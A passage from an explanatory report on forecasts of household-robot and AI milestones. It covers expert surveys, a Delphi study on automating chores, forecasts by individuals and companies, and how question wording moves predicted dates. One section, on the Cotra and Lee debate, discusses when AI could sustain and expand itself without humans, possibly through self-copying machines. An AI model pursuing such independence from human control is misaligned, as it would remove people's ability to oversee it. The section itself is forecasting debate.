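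The same respondents were far too pessimistic about mathematics. In 2016 they expected to wait 43 years for a machine that could routinely prove publishable theorems. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, and they expected machines to do laundry long before then. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Claude's proof of one Millennium Prize problem, the Riemann hypothesis, as correct in November 2026. Alpöge guided Claude, whereas the survey's wording allows no human input beyond the list of problems, but the 2050 forecast still looks much too late. Some of the 2023 respondents also named an occupation that machines would be among the last to take over, and the largest group of answers was computer and mathematical jobs.

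The respondents underestimated how much harder chores would be for AI than proofs, even though Moravec had described this pattern in the 1980s, so excessive optimism about AI does not fully explain their errors. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander credits the 352 experts surveyed with predicting the AI revolution, but they also predicted a laundry robot that had not arrived.

None of the surveys recruited participants through a robotics conference, which may be part of the reason. In a separate 2017 survey, roboticists gave a median of 2065 for when machines will outperform people at everything, only eight years later than the machine-learning researchers' median, though the two groups might disagree more about when robots will be able to fold shirts.

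### How much housework time AI could save

In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked AI experts about 17 kinds of unpaid work at home, including cleaning, cooking and looking after children. For each task, the experts estimated what percentage of the time people currently spend on it "can be automated" five and ten years later. The panel had 65 experts, 29 from the UK and 36 from Japan, according to Scimex's *AI could help us cut down 39% of our chores*. It included academics, people in corporate laboratories and start-ups, and people on the business side, such as in venture capital.

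The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts first answer alone, then see a summary of everyone's answers and may revise their own. Here they could also read the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates. All but eight changed something, and the estimates moved somewhat closer together. These are the final averages for some of the tasks:

| Task | Time saved in five years | Time saved in ten years |
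|---|---|---|
| Grocery shopping | 45% | 59% |
| Dish washing | 33% | 47% |
| Household cleaning | 34% | 46% |
| Ironing and folding | 31% | 44% |
| Laundry | 29% | 43% |
| Physical childcare | 12% | 21% |
| Average of all 17 tasks | 27% | 39% |

The 39 per cent is a simple average over the tasks, so making and mending clothes counts as much as cooking. It is not the share of all housework time that AI would save. The figure for each task is the share of time the experts thought AI could save on it, which for grocery shopping was 59 per cent. Becher's *Why Don't We Have Robot Maids Yet?* (2025) wrongly reports this as a 59 per cent chance that grocery shopping could be fully automated by 2033. The experts answered between September 2020 and June 2021, so their ten-year forecasts are for 2030 or 2031 rather than 2033.

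If a clean takes three hours, the 46 per cent saving estimated for cleaning is about 83 minutes, which leaves a person with 97 minutes of work. On average, the panel did not expect robots to reach the housecleaning milestone by 2031. Averaged across all the tasks, individual experts' forecasts of the time AI would save within ten years ranged from 9 to 72 per cent.

Shopping probably came first because the researchers defined automation as any use of AI technology. An app that reorders milk would count, even though it doesn't physically handle anything. The figure for childcare is low partly because many of the experts considered what parents would accept and what households could afford, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues had told them to consider only what would be technically possible.

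The period covered by the five-year estimates has passed, but it is hard to say how accurate they were. By mid-2026 robots could fold most ordinary clothes in a laboratory, but hardly any household owned one that did. Whether 31 per cent of ironing and folding time "can be automated" depends on whether laboratory ability or household use counts. The cleaning estimate is also hard to judge because robot vacuums were already saving people time when the experts answered.

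UK experts expected 42 per cent automation in ten years, compared with 36 per cent among Japanese experts. Most of the gap came from the men. British men averaged 46 per cent and Japanese men 35, while women in both countries averaged about 38. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that Japanese men see little demand for such machines because they do so little housework. Working-age men in Japan spend 18 per cent as much time on it as women do, compared with 56 per cent in the UK. This explanation is speculative, since the sample was small and not random, and the groups may also have differed in age. But the results do show that the average forecast depended heavily on which experts were asked. Experts in research and development, who are closest to building the products, gave the lowest average of the three professional groups, at 35 per cent.

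### Forecasts by individuals and companies

Individual forecasts are difficult to compare because nearly every forecaster had a different test in mind.

| Forecaster | Test | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson, 2011–12 | AI can do about 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people | 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050, 90% by 2100 |
| Michael Littman, 2011–12 | Roughly human-level machine intelligence | 10% chance by 2050, 50% by 2062, 90% by 2112 |
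| Steve Potter, 2015 | A robot butler that can convince you it is human | More than 100 years |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | A robot that can get around just about any US home | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | Dexterous robot hands are generally available | No earlier than 2030, but by 2040 |

Nilsson and Littman answered different questions in Kruel's email survey, so the gap of only 12 years between their even-odds dates doesn't show that they nearly agreed. Nilsson replaced Kruel's question with a version of his own Employment Test, which machines could pass while people still did all the cleaning, provided that cleaning fell within the remaining 20 per cent. Littman kept Kruel's vaguer wording. He later said that his 2050 date was mostly tongue-in-cheek and came from extending a trend in algorithms for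 a logic problem.

Potter, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on robots controlled by living rat neurons. His estimate comes from notes of a conversation published by AI Impacts (2015), in which he also argued that the brain is much more complex than the futurist Ray Kurzweil appears to believe. The estimate is mainly about when a robot could imitate a human, although it sounds like a very pessimistic forecast about housework. A very lifelike robot might pass his test with mediocre cleaning, since human butlers also vary in skill, but a robot that cleaned perfectly would fail if it didn't look human.

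Brooks chose tests much closer to the milestone. He noted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026) that no laboratory had yet demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any home, so his earliest date for one had held. A "no earlier than" forecast is fairly safe because only an early success can prove it wrong. His deadline of 2040 for dexterous hands is riskier, but it is more informative about when a robot might be able to clean hard-to-reach places.

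Company promises, by contrast, tend to be too optimistic. According to Becher, Elon Musk envisages fleets of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, cooking, mowing lawns and caring for elderly people at home, though the robots would probably start in factories. In July 2024 Musk said that Tesla would produce useful humanoids in small numbers for its own use in 2025 and, he hoped, in large numbers for other companies in 2026. In January 2026 he told investors that Optimus was not yet doing a material amount of work in Tesla's factories. Weave also promised a tidying robot, but cut it back to one that only folds laundry.

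These companies are trying to attract customers and investors, which is a reason to trust their dates less. The dates also usually refer to production or delivery rather than to what the robot can do, so 1X could deliver every NEO on schedule even if none could clean a bathroom unaided.

Robots have sometimes progressed faster than forecast, though. They completed most of the events in Holson's Humanoid Olympics sooner than he predicted.

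### Cotra and Lee on physical work without people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI will become "self-sufficient". Their dates can be compared because they use the same test, which is whether AI systems and machines could maintain themselves and keep expanding if every human died. The machines would have to mine raw materials, run power stations, make chips and repair one another. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

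Self-sufficiency is far harder than housecleaning, but much of the disagreement applies to both. Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because of their "brains". If she is right, better software could make thousands of existing machines useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements, and a human body works for decades, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days.

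Tau's cleaning visits support Cotra on the first point, because the robot's body can do most of the jobs when a person controls it. But the visits are too short to test Lee's argument about repairs.

Lee also draws on the history of simpler robots. Six years before the interview, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, essentially boxes on wheels, were bringing people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or more affordable, repairable machines. If household robots follow the same path, most homes still won't have one long after the first robot passes the working test.

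Cotra asked whether extrapolation would be justified once adequate robots existed and production was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably with volume, but not that reliability improves as predictably. He said Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of driving situations correctly about ten years ago, but it proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99 per cent. It is also hard to predict when a robot that can make the bed in two homes out of three will become reliable.

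They also disagree about the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects businesses to use specialised machines for 95 to 99 per cent of a job and pay a person to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Housework could easily go the same way, with a cleaner coming once a fortnight to do the bathroom and free any machine stuck under the sofa. Families would get most of the benefit, and nobody would have much reason to pay for the last step needed to reach the milestone.

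Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the harder physical tasks all at around the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essay writing. The trials of broadly trained robots give her view some support, since practice at many tasks makes new ones easier to learn. But those robots still need fine-tuning for most new chores, which language models mostly don't. She also thinks AI might become self-sufficient without humanoids, by designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, in which case robots' progress at housework would not be a warning sign.

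Cotra said she would push her date back if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee said he would bring his forward if the number of cheap, reliable humanoids grew quickly, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. The fall in the average price of Unitree's humanoids is slight evidence of this kind, although it concerns price and not reliability.

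### How wording moves the date

Small changes in a question can move a forecast by decades. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. Others were asked the same about every occupation, and their combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't. One possible reason is that the second group had just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have brought the difficulties to mind.

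Forecasts also vary with the format of the answer. On the question about every task, people who named a year for a 50 per cent chance said 17 years on average, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

For housework, the biggest difference is probably between doing one chore and cleaning a whole home, which none of these surveys asked about. The nearest item is installing the electrical wiring in a new home, given only the information that a human would get. The 2023 respondents expected this in 2040, 17 years away and well after laundry folding. Like cleaning, wiring is a long physical job in an unfamiliar building. It is only a rough guide, because a new home has no clutter and mistakes in wiring are more dangerous than mistakes in cleaning.

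A first demonstration can also come long before a product that people can afford. Brooks allowed at least nine years between the two for a home-navigating robot. If a forecast doesn't specify the kind of home, it might come true first in new flats with very little furniture, or in houses that people have redesigned for robots.

The state of robots in December 2026 shows how far apart the answers can be:

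| Wording | True by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Robots clean customers' homes for money | Yes, but an operator helps to control Tau's robots |
| A robot can tidy a living room it has never seen, unaided | Yes, in 40 per cent of Figure's trials |
| A robot can fold laundry as well as a shop employee | Nearly, in one laboratory |
| A robot can fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | No |
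| A household can buy a robot that does a full clean unaided | No |
| A robot does a full clean as well as a paid cleaner, in the same time, in homes nobody has prepared | No |

Becher writes that experts consider robot maids possible by the 2030s. Under the first wording in the table, they arrived in July 2026. Under the last, the 2030s could end without one, and this would not prove the experts wrong, because they only called robot maids possible.
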